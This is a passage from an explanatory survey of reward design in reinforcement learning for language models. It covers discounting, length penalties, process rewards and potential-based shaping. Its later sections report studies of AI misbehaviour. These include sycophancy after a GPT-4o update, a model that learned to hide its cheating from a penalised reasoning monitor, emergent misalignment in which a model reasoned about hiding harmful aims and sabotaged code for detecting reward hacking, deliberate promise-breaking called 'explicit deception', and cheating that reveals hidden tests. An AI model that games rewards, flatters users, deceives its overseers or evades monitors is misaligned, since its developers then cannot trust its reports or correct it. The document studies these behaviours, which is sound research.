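At γ = 0.9999, the less accurate policy has the higher discounted return, but the order reverses once γ exceeds about 0.99994. At γ = 0.99999, another 1,000 tokens are worthwhile if they raise accuracy by more than about 1% of its current value, compared with about 10% at γ = 0.9999.

In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, Ayoub and colleagues argue that mild discounting need not cost any accuracy. For γ close to 1, the expected return is approximately

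p [ 1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1) ],

where p is the accuracy and L the average length of a correct response. As γ approaches 1, accuracy comes first and length only breaks ties, so a Blackwell-optimal policy gives the shortest correct responses among the most accurate policies. In practice, two policies rarely have exactly the same accuracy. Any γ that an engineer actually uses will accept some loss of accuracy in exchange for a large enough saving.

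In one method, the reward is γᴷ times the reward for correctness, plus an undiscounted reward for format, where γ is the discount factor and K is the number of reasoning tokens. When the whole response was discounted instead, accuracy fell by 0.5 to 1 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, and the model sometimes left out required tags or dropped zeros from long numbers.

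They trained four models with GRPO, two on GSM8K and the competition problems in MATH, and two larger ones on a broader collection of maths problems. The table shows six of the twelve comparisons.

| Model and test | Accuracy at γ = 1 | Accuracy with discounting | Tokens at γ = 1 | Tokens with discounting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 91.1% | 91.1% | 218 | 170 |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 80.9% | 81.1% | 125 | 109 |
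| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 64.8% | 64.6% | 491 | 385 |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 24.5% | 24.8% | 328 | 258 |
| Phi-4, Olympiad problems | 36.9% | 35.7% | 1,060 | 708 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, Olympiad problems | 35.1% | 34.8% | 798 | 684 |

On the other tests, discounting made responses shorter and accuracy rose, but some of the accuracy gains come from very few problems. Phi-4's rise from 14% to 19.3% on the AIME 2025 competition amounts to fewer than two of the 30 questions.

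Ayoub and colleagues also chose γ separately for each model. Among the discounted runs whose training accuracy at least matched the undiscounted run, they kept the one with the shortest responses. The results therefore show that a suitable γ exists, but they don't establish that every value near 1 is safe. In a separate test with Qwen3 1.7B, lower values reduced accuracy. Strong discounting can also make a model stop early and lose its ability to reason, so they penalise rapid changes relative to a recent copy of the model. They recommend searching for the lowest γ that preserves training accuracy.

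GRPO's division by the standard deviation can give a tiny discount a large effect. Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026), in *Learning When to Think*, point out that this happens when every response in a group is correct. Suppose four responses take 1,000 tokens and four take 1,100. At γ = 0.99999 their rewards are 0.9901 and 0.9891, but their advantages are +1 and −1, the same as for right and wrong answers in an evenly split group. If only the mean were subtracted, the advantages would be about ±0.0005, a thousandth of the ±0.5 for right and wrong answers.

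A single γ also penalizes length equally on easy and difficult questions. Kassenaar and colleagues therefore have the model begin each response by choosing to answer quickly, reason briefly or reason at length. A correct answer of L tokens receives a reward of 1.3 × 0.99984ᴸ in the quick mode, 1.2 × 0.99994ᴸ in the brief mode and 1 in the long mode. The quick mode gives the highest reward up to about 800 tokens, the brief mode from there to about 3,000, and the long mode beyond that. Answers that exceed a mode's token limit count as wrong, because otherwise the model could choose the quick mode and still reason at length.

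The trained 1.5-billion-parameter model chose the quick mode more often on easier problems. On held-out MATH problems, its average response length fell from 4,796 tokens to 2,811, while accuracy fell from 79.6% to 78.2%. The reward may explain part of the drop in accuracy. A correct quick answer of 256 tokens earns 1.25, so a model that is right 81% of the time with such answers scores higher on average than one that is always right with long answers.

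### Discounting across turns

Discounting per turn can be much harsher than it looks. An extra turn that changes nothing still multiplies every later reward by another factor of γ, an effect that *ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls a "length tax". At γ = 0.95, the extra turn reduces the value of those rewards to earlier turns by 5%. For a 500-token turn, this equals a γ of about 0.9999 per token, the value at which the less accurate policy won in the example above.

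They trained Qwen3.5 models of three sizes on AppWorld, where an agent completes everyday tasks across several applications and automatic tests check the final state. Changing γ from 1 to 0.95 reduced the success rate from 71.5% to 68.5% for the 4B model, from 78.2% to 68.2% for the 9B model and from 78.7% to 65.1% for the 35B model. The 9B model's results by difficulty were:

| Tasks | Turns at γ = 1 | Turns at γ = 0.95 | Success at γ = 1 | Success at γ = 0.95 |
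| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 16.4 | 14.0 | 95.2% | 88.6% |
| Medium | 21.5 | 18.0 | 78.7% | 64.8% |
| Hard | 31.2 | 24.1 | 19.4% | 9.8% |

The 9B model's success on easy tasks fell by more than six points, although Ma, Zhu and colleagues write that success on these tasks hardly changed. Their description does hold for the 4B model.

They also tried discounting only when every attempt in a group had succeeded, which seemed unlikely to reduce accuracy. The 9B model's success rate still fell to 73.6%, and its success rate on hard tasks fell from 19.4% to 15.4%. Learning to finish solved tasks sooner apparently made the agent stop too soon on others.

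Discounting can help when extra turns serve no purpose. Liu, Sims and colleagues trained a model to guess a number between 1 and 50, telling it after each guess whether the number was higher or lower. With lower values of γ, the model used fewer turns and learned binary search, which needs at most six guesses. With γ = 1 and no other penalty per turn, a slow search that always finds the number earns as much as binary search.

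A low γ also worked well in a system for writing GPU kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. In Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, the model writes a kernel, sees how it performs and revises it over four training turns. A correct kernel scores 0.3 plus its speed relative to a standard implementation, and an incorrect one scores 0. Each turn's return is its own score plus the discounted scores of later turns. For three turns, this could give:

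| Kernel | Score | Return at γ = 0.4 | Return at γ = 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First turn: incorrect | 0 | 0.61 | 1.79 |
| Second turn: correct, half the standard speed | 0.8 | 1.52 | 2.24 |
| Third turn: correct, 1.5 times the standard speed | 1.8 | 1.80 | 1.80 |

The first attempt gets some credit for leading to a good kernel. But at γ = 0.8, the slow second kernel earns a higher return than the fast third one. This may be why 0.4 worked better over eight turns, since Kevin's training compares all turns on a task within one group. In the final test, with 16 attempts of eight turns each, Kevin and a version trained on single turns both found a correct kernel for 82% of tasks. Kevin's best kernels averaged 1.10 times the standard speed, compared with 0.85 for the single-turn version.

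Discounting doesn't give Kevin an incentive to stop early, because the number of training turns is fixed and each turn has its own score. In AppWorld, the agent decides when to finish, so γ affects episode length as well as credit assignment.

Rewarding later revisions can weaken a model's first attempt. The model trained with γ = 0.4 did worse on its first turn than models trained with some other settings. *MusaCoder* (2026) warns that rewarding the last or best turn encourages weak first attempts followed by repairs, so it keeps most of the training signal on the first turn.

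### Explicit length penalties and format rewards

Designers more often leave γ at 1 and make the reward depend on response length. Yang, Jiang and colleagues describe several versions. ThinkPrune gives zero reward to any response over a length limit, and lowers the limit between training rounds. DAPO's penalty grows as a response gets further past a threshold length. LEASH raises its penalty while responses exceed a target length and lowers it when they are shorter.

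Subtracting a penalty per token differs from discounting when the model is likely to fail. Suppose a 3,000-token attempt has a 20% chance of success, and an immediate empty answer earns 0. With a penalty of 0.0001 per token, the attempt has an expected reward of 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, so the empty answer is better. With discounting at γ = 0.9999 instead, the attempt is worth 0.2 × 0.74 = 0.15, so trying is better. A subtracted penalty can therefore teach a model to abandon hard questions, much as a step penalty can teach an agent to enter a pit. Ayoub and colleagues point out that the two methods agree when the penalty is small enough, but the penalty in this example is much too large for that.

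Shortening a model's reasoning somewhat can leave accuracy unchanged or even improve it. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) compared several methods of length control on three models, using four maths and two coding benchmarks. Accuracy peaked at an intermediate length with every method. This is consistent with the small changes in accuracy that Ayoub and colleagues found, and with the losses at lower γ. But the best length depends on the task, and in Kevin a length penalty made performance worse during training.

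A format reward rewards a response for following a layout that the checking program can read, such as putting the reasoning and answer inside the right tags. In *Ring-Zero*, responses quickly grew longer under one version of this reward while the reward stayed flat, because the model added useless text at the end. A stricter version, which required the response to stop right after the last closing tag, prevented this. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses no format rewards because they can discourage exploration.

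Rewarding an intermediate result can fail too. Baronio and colleagues rewarded kernels that merely compiled or ran, and the model learned to write kernels that compiled but gave wrong results. GRPO makes this failure more likely because, on a task where every kernel is incorrect, only compiling can give one response a higher reward than another.

### Process rewards and why adding them up fails

An outcome reward depends only on the final result, while a process reward scores each step. The scores usually come from a process reward model, which learns from human labels or from how often continuations of a partial solution succeed. With process rewards, *DeepSeekMath* calculates a token's advantage by adding the normalised scores for the token's step and all later steps.

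When step rewards are added together, the total depends on the number of steps. Suppose a response has three useful steps that raise the chance of a correct answer from 0.2 to 0.9, and the model then adds five sentences that restate them. A process reward model might give each of the eight a reward of 0.9, since none contains an error.

| Response | Sum of scores | Lowest score | Change in chance of success |
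| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three useful steps | 2.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| The same, with five empty steps added | 7.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

*Stop Summation* (2025) reports that some models trained on summed step scores produced a great deal of thinking without solving the problem, because the reward model scored thinking steps highly. Others put everything into one very long step, because a baseline subtracted more from responses with more steps. Still others replied only "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday". A sum therefore favours many steps or few depending on the sign of the typical step reward after any baseline is subtracted. The same is true for an agent that can choose when to end an episode. To fix this, the paper credits each step with the lowest score from that point on, so extra steps can't raise the total.

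Rewarding each step for how much it changes the chance of success also removes the gain from padding. *Rewarding Progress* (2024) measures this chance as the probability Φ that a separate model, the prover, will reach the right answer. The reward for a step is Φ(after) − Φ(before), which is potential-based shaping with γ = 1. An empty step gets no reward, and the rewards for a mistake and its correction add up to zero. The prover has to differ from the model being trained, because rewards based on the model's own chance of success lead to the same updates as the outcome reward alone.

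### Where the resemblance to potentials ends

The theorem from the section on potentials requires Φ to be zero at the end of an episode. The shaping rewards then add up to −Φ(s₀), which is the same for every response to a question. GRPO cancels this sum when it subtracts the group mean, so a correct potential has no effect if the algorithm compares only total rewards. It can help only by changing how much credit each step receives.

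*ProCredit* deliberately breaks the rule that the final potential must be zero. It runs the task's acceptance tests after every turn and adds a reward of 0.5 times the change in the fraction that pass. In its example, a user wants one alarm moved and two others switched off. An agent that only reads the list of alarms scores 0, one that makes two of the three changes scores 0.33, and one that finishes scores 1.5. Setting the final potential to zero would cancel the 0.33, so both failures would score 0. With the 4B model, 55% of the groups in which every attempt failed contained such differences in progress.

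Adding this final progress to the total reward didn't consistently beat ordinary GRPO. Crediting it to the turn where it happened did:

| Success rate on AppWorld | 4B | 9B | 35B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO, outcome only | 66.3% | 72.8% | 75.0% |
| Final progress added to the total | 65.4% | 74.8% | 76.4% |
| Progress credited to each turn | 71.5% | 78.2% | 78.7% |

The advantage shrinks with model size. At 35B, another method that used only the outcome reached 78.5%.

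Ma, Zhu and colleagues prove that their total reward has the same best policies as the outcome reward if some policy can always complete the task. Unlike the original theorem, their result doesn't cover how the reward ranks imperfect policies. A policy that succeeds half the time and makes no progress when it fails scores 0.75. One that succeeds 40% of the time and passes 90% of the tests when it fails scores 0.87, so the less successful policy ranks higher.

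Other methods follow the formula but drop a different condition. *PGPO* (2026) estimates its potentials from the current group of attempts, so they change during training, but the classical proof requires fixed potentials. *TACO* (2026) uses the correctness of a trial answer before and after a tool call as its potential. It treats the theorem as motivation for the design rather than a guarantee, partly because GRPO normalises the rewards afterwards. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) takes a similar view because the true value function is unavailable.

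*SHAPE* (2026) gives up the guarantee to shorten reasoning. It rewards each segment with γΦ(after) − Φ(before), where Φ is the chance of success and γ is lower for longer segments. If a long segment has γ = 0.9, raising the chance of success from 0.05 to 0.10 gives a reward of 0.09 − 0.05 = 0.04, but raising it from 0.50 to 0.55 gives 0.495 − 0.50 = −0.005. The model can therefore explore at length while it is far from a solution, but later it has to make more progress to get a positive reward for a segment of the same length.

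All these methods depend on the accuracy of Φ. Acceptance tests measure the state of the environment, but a learned scorer can be wrong in ways that training exploits. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) cites evidence that trained process reward models do worse than prompted language models on problems unlike their training data. It instead takes its step scores from a general-purpose model that it doesn't train for the task. This avoids fitting a scorer to one kind of problem, but the agent still earns credit for whatever the scorer rates as progress.

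## What reward tuning has done to language models

Companies usually train a chatbot on several reward signals at once, so they have to choose how much to weight each one, as the designers of walking robots do. In April 2025 OpenAI changed the mix of signals for GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong and why the company's tests missed it.

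### User feedback as a reward

The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is informative because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer a response that agrees with them. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

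A small change in weights can have this effect. Suppose a frank response scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user feedback, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If feedback has a weight of w, the totals are 0.8 + 0.5w and 0.6 + 0.9w, so the flattering response scores higher once w exceeds 0.5. At a weight of 0.45, the frank response is ahead by only 0.02, and a small increase in the weight could reverse the order.

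The new version did well on OpenAI's automated tests, though none of the tests used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI also tried the version on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But the trial's measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which were also part of the reward, so the trial was not a fully independent check. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the positive user data, and later called that decision wrong.

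The rollout finished on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday OpenAI could see from early use that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and says it will block a launch over behaviour problems even when other metrics look good.

The reward also had a short horizon. OpenAI admitted in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it "focused too much on short-term feedback" and paid too little attention to how people's use of the chatbot changes over time. A user clicks the button right after reading a response, before finding out whether the advice was good.

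### A penalty that taught a model to cheat silently

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to find out whether a model is cheating. In a training run at Google, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached this reasoning, as Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe. A model can avoid such a penalty by no longer cheating or by no longer mentioning it. Suppose an honest attempt earns 0.5 on average and a cheating one earns 0.9:

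| Behaviour | No penalty | Penalty of 0.3 for mentioning it | Penalty of 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Work honestly | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cheat and mention it | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Cheat silently | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Cheating silently earns the most under either penalty, and a larger penalty would not change that.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google's safety report on the Gemini 4 Argon model. Over the course of training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google found this by examining the solutions as well as the reasoning, since someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was cheating less.

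The 61% fall overstates how many hacks the model stopped mentioning. If the number of hacks rose in line with the 26% figure, from 100 to 126, then hacks it didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, but hacks it did mention fell only from 89 to 80. Most of the 61% fall must then have come from the model using fewer such terms per hack, or using them less when it wasn't hacking.

This small run was not part of any released model, including Argon. In a similar run without the penalty on reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the decline. Google gives the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

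### When learning to cheat changes other behaviour

The faults described so far appeared in the behaviour that the reward affected directly. In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* that cheating on programming tasks can also make a model behave badly in situations unrelated to programming.

They started with a model trained only to predict text and taught it about ways to cheat on programming tests, using either invented documents or instructions. One trick ends the test program early with a signal that means success. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training, choosing tasks where these tricks worked.

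The model learned to cheat, and at about the same time its scores on tests of other misbehaviour got worse. When the researchers asked about its goals, about half of its responses included reasoning about hiding harmful aims. When they asked it to help write code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time, though it had not been trained to do either of these things.

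Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made the model behave well in chats, but the misbehaviour continued when it worked as an agent. Three remedies worked better:

- preventing the model from cheating during training;
- making the safety training more varied;
- telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable, which the researchers call inoculation prompting.

Inoculation reduced the misbehaviour by 75% to 90%, although the model still cheated on almost every task. A plausible explanation is that cheating against the developers' wishes teaches a model that it is the kind of system that defies them, while cheating with permission doesn't.

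The experiment shows that the effect can occur, but not how often it does in normal training, because the researchers taught the model the tricks and chose tasks where the tricks worked. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found the same pattern in separate training runs, where misalignment rose when models began to hack and did not rise if they never learned to. Models trained with inoculation prompts scored about as well as those that never hacked.

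That study also tested whether a belief could replace the prompt. The researchers trained a model on documents implying that reward hacking is compatible with good behaviour. The model expressed this belief when questioned and defended it in debate, but the belief did not protect it from the wider misalignment. A model's stated belief about cheating is apparently not enough to explain why inoculation works.

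Inoculation may also hide some of the problem. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can leave behind misbehaviour that appears only in certain contexts. A model that has learned to cheat when it has permission might cheat again when something in a user's request resembles that permission. Preventing the cheating avoids this risk but requires the developer to find the loopholes first.

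### Does training make a model want reward?

Cheating may spread because the model learns a general aim of scoring well, not just a set of tricks. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, suggest that a model can learn to treat the evaluator as separate from the task, and can then satisfy the evaluator without doing the task. Whether training tends to produce such an aim is disputed.

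Alex Turner argued in "Reward is not the optimization target" (2022) that people too easily assume a system trained with reward will care about reward. In the training methods covered here, the reward is a number in the update rule. In GRPO, for example, the update makes the tokens of an above-average response more likely, but the model does not need the score as an input. Training strengthens whatever produced the response. The corridor agent that paced back and forth for its bonus could learn to do so without any concept of a bonus. By this argument, training with reward does not automatically give a system a reason to care about reward, or to seize control of the process that assigns it.

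Others reply that the argument explains how one update works but not which habits prevail over many updates. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) considers models that understand their training well enough to aim at reward directly. Such a model would do well under almost any reward function, so training could favour it over one with many separate habits. Turner is still right that this outcome isn't guaranteed, but his argument doesn't rule it out, so the dispute is largely about what training produces in practice.

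Reward-seeking is hard to observe, because a model that does what earns reward behaves just like one that does what its developers want whenever the same behaviour satisfies both. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separate the two by changing what a model believes. They train one copy of a model on invented documents in which the grader, the program that scores responses, rewards one behaviour and the developers prefer the opposite. They train a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The more the copies' behaviour follows what the grader supposedly rewards, the more reward-seeking the model is.

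They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then found that it could complete its programming task only by breaking the promise. The table gives the share of attempts in which it did:

| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
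| --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In each case, the developers' supposed preference was the opposite of the grader's. In one transcript, the late version planned its broken promise and called it "explicit deception". It had already broken the promise in close to 87% of attempts before reading any documents, so believing that the grader rewards finishing the task left its behaviour about the same, while believing that the grader rewards honesty changed it.

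Preferences about programming style, such as single or double quotation marks, gave a similar result. Over 14 sets of tasks, later versions increasingly followed the grader rather than users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. When the documents set two of those three against each other instead, behaviour changed much less between versions. If the model had simply become more willing to follow whatever it had read, these comparisons would have changed too.

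Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat by editing the files that tested their code. One shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The other shifted by 15 points, compared with 2. The documents never mentioned the tricks the models had learned, so the results support the idea that learning to cheat strengthens a broader tendency to please the grader.

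The evidence that reward-seeking grew over training comes from one run of one model, mostly on short programming tasks. The method also needed a lot of adjustment to give reliable results, so a finding of no reward-seeking in a new model could mean that the documents had not worked. Nor does it show whether a model values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals. The results do show that reward training can make a model act on its beliefs about what earns reward, even against its developers' wishes.

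Researchers have found signs of this outside such tests. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation by the nonprofit METR in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. Its detected cheating rate was the highest of any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. In December 2026, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covered a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models were far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Less cheating alone doesn't show that a model has stopped optimizing for the grader, since a reward-seeking model would also cheat less if it predicted that it would be caught.

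Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) proposes a mathematical framework to explain why some traits become more common during training. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, including reward-seeking.

Training on more varied tasks may strengthen attention to the grader relative to tricks that work on only one task. Suppose a trick adds 0.5 to the reward on only one task, attention to the grader adds 0.1 on every task, and each update strengthens a habit in proportion to the reward it adds. After 1,000 updates on one task, the trick has gained 500 and attention to the grader 100. If the same 1,000 updates are spread evenly over ten tasks, each with its own trick, every trick gains only 50 while attention to the grader still gains 100. More varied training is the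 usual remedy for narrow faults, so if this prediction holds, developers who use it to remove the tricks may encourage reward-seeking instead.

### Shortening the horizon on purpose

A developer can also make some forms of cheating unprofitable by changing how far ahead training looks. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, study reward hacks that take several steps, such as disabling a sensor now to collect more reward later. Ordinary training reinforces the first step because of the reward that follows. Their method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, trains each step only on

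r(s, a) + approval(s, a),

which is equivalent to setting γ = 0. The approval is an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later. For a language model, a step is typically a whole response or turn, not a token.

As described in the section on potentials, an agent with an ideal potential can also learn at γ = 0. That potential contains the true value of every later reward, including rewards for cheating, so it leaves the best policy unchanged. MONA, by contrast, is meant to change the best policy. The overseer does not approve a step without seeing a good reason for it, however much reward the step would eventually bring.

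In the simplest of the three experiments, an agent in a small grid is meant to push one box into a hole, which earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Each move costs 0.01. A camera monitors the hole, and if the agent first blocks the camera's view with another box, the episode continues and the agent can earn another 1 by pushing in a second box. Suppose the intended route takes 5 moves and this hack takes 15. The undiscounted returns are 1 − 0.05 = 0.95 and 2 − 0.15 = 1.85, so ordinary training favours the hack.

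Suppose MONA's approval for a move is the value of finishing the intended task from wherever the move leads. A first move towards the goal leaves 4 more moves and is worth 0.96, while a move towards the camera might leave 6 and be worth 0.94. The agent therefore heads for the hole. In the experiment, the fully short-sighted agent did not learn to block the camera, but agents with a longer horizon did.

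The other two experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, an earlier Google language model, on tasks with two steps:

| Task | Hack under ordinary training | Result with MONA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | Wrote correct but very simple tests, then code that passed them without solving the problem | Lower training reward, but better results on separate, thorough tests |
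| Summarise a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary | Hinted at nationality through the tone of the summary | Decisions did not depend on nationality |

In the loan task, the researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the "correct" decision every time and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A separate model penalised any mention of nationality. The model trained in the ordinary way almost completely avoided the penalty, yet it scored higher than it could have without using nationality. In one example, it described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality, the model's decisions changed too.

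Both methods received the same rewards in these two tasks, so the difference comes from the horizon. The programming task was somewhat artificial because the researchers instructed the model to write incorrect solutions at the start, so that training had something to improve.

The method stops working if the approval depends on what happens after a step. In another version of the loan task, a fixed copy of the model made the decision from each summary, and the approval was the score of that decision. The model being trained learned once again to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. This rules out many process rewards for language models, which rate a step by how often attempts that continue from it succeed. Approval has to be based on whether the step looks sensible beforehand.

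MONA also can't prevent a hack that takes only one step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. Sycophancy is another example, because a flattering response earns its thumbs-up immediately. Even for longer hacks, MONA only removes the incentive, so a model that has learned to cheat elsewhere might still cheat.

MONA's main drawback is that the agent can't learn good plans that its overseer doesn't understand. In 2016 AlphaGo, a Go program, played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first thought was a blunder and later called brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, whose reward hacking they expected developers to detect and correct. They recommended better monitoring first, but warned that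 training against a monitor can teach a model to evade it. This later happened in Google's run with penalised reasoning.

Developers can choose a horizon between one step and the whole episode. In the grid, a longer horizon helped the agent finish the task when the approval was inaccurate, but made it more likely to find the hack. With moderately inaccurate approval, some intermediate horizons gave good results without hacking. A cut-off after a fixed number of steps differs from a low γ because it gives full weight to rewards before that point and none to later ones.

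It remains unclear whether an approval learned from data would be good enough. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, compared three cases in the grid task:

| Training | Blocked the camera and hacked | Did the intended task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows show results after about a million training steps, from data that the original researchers released. Heath's run, in the last row, had only 1,536 steps. His agent rarely pushed even one box into the hole, so it was unlikely to complete the longer hack either. Its 0% is therefore weak evidence about whether learned approval would keep a more capable agent from cheating.
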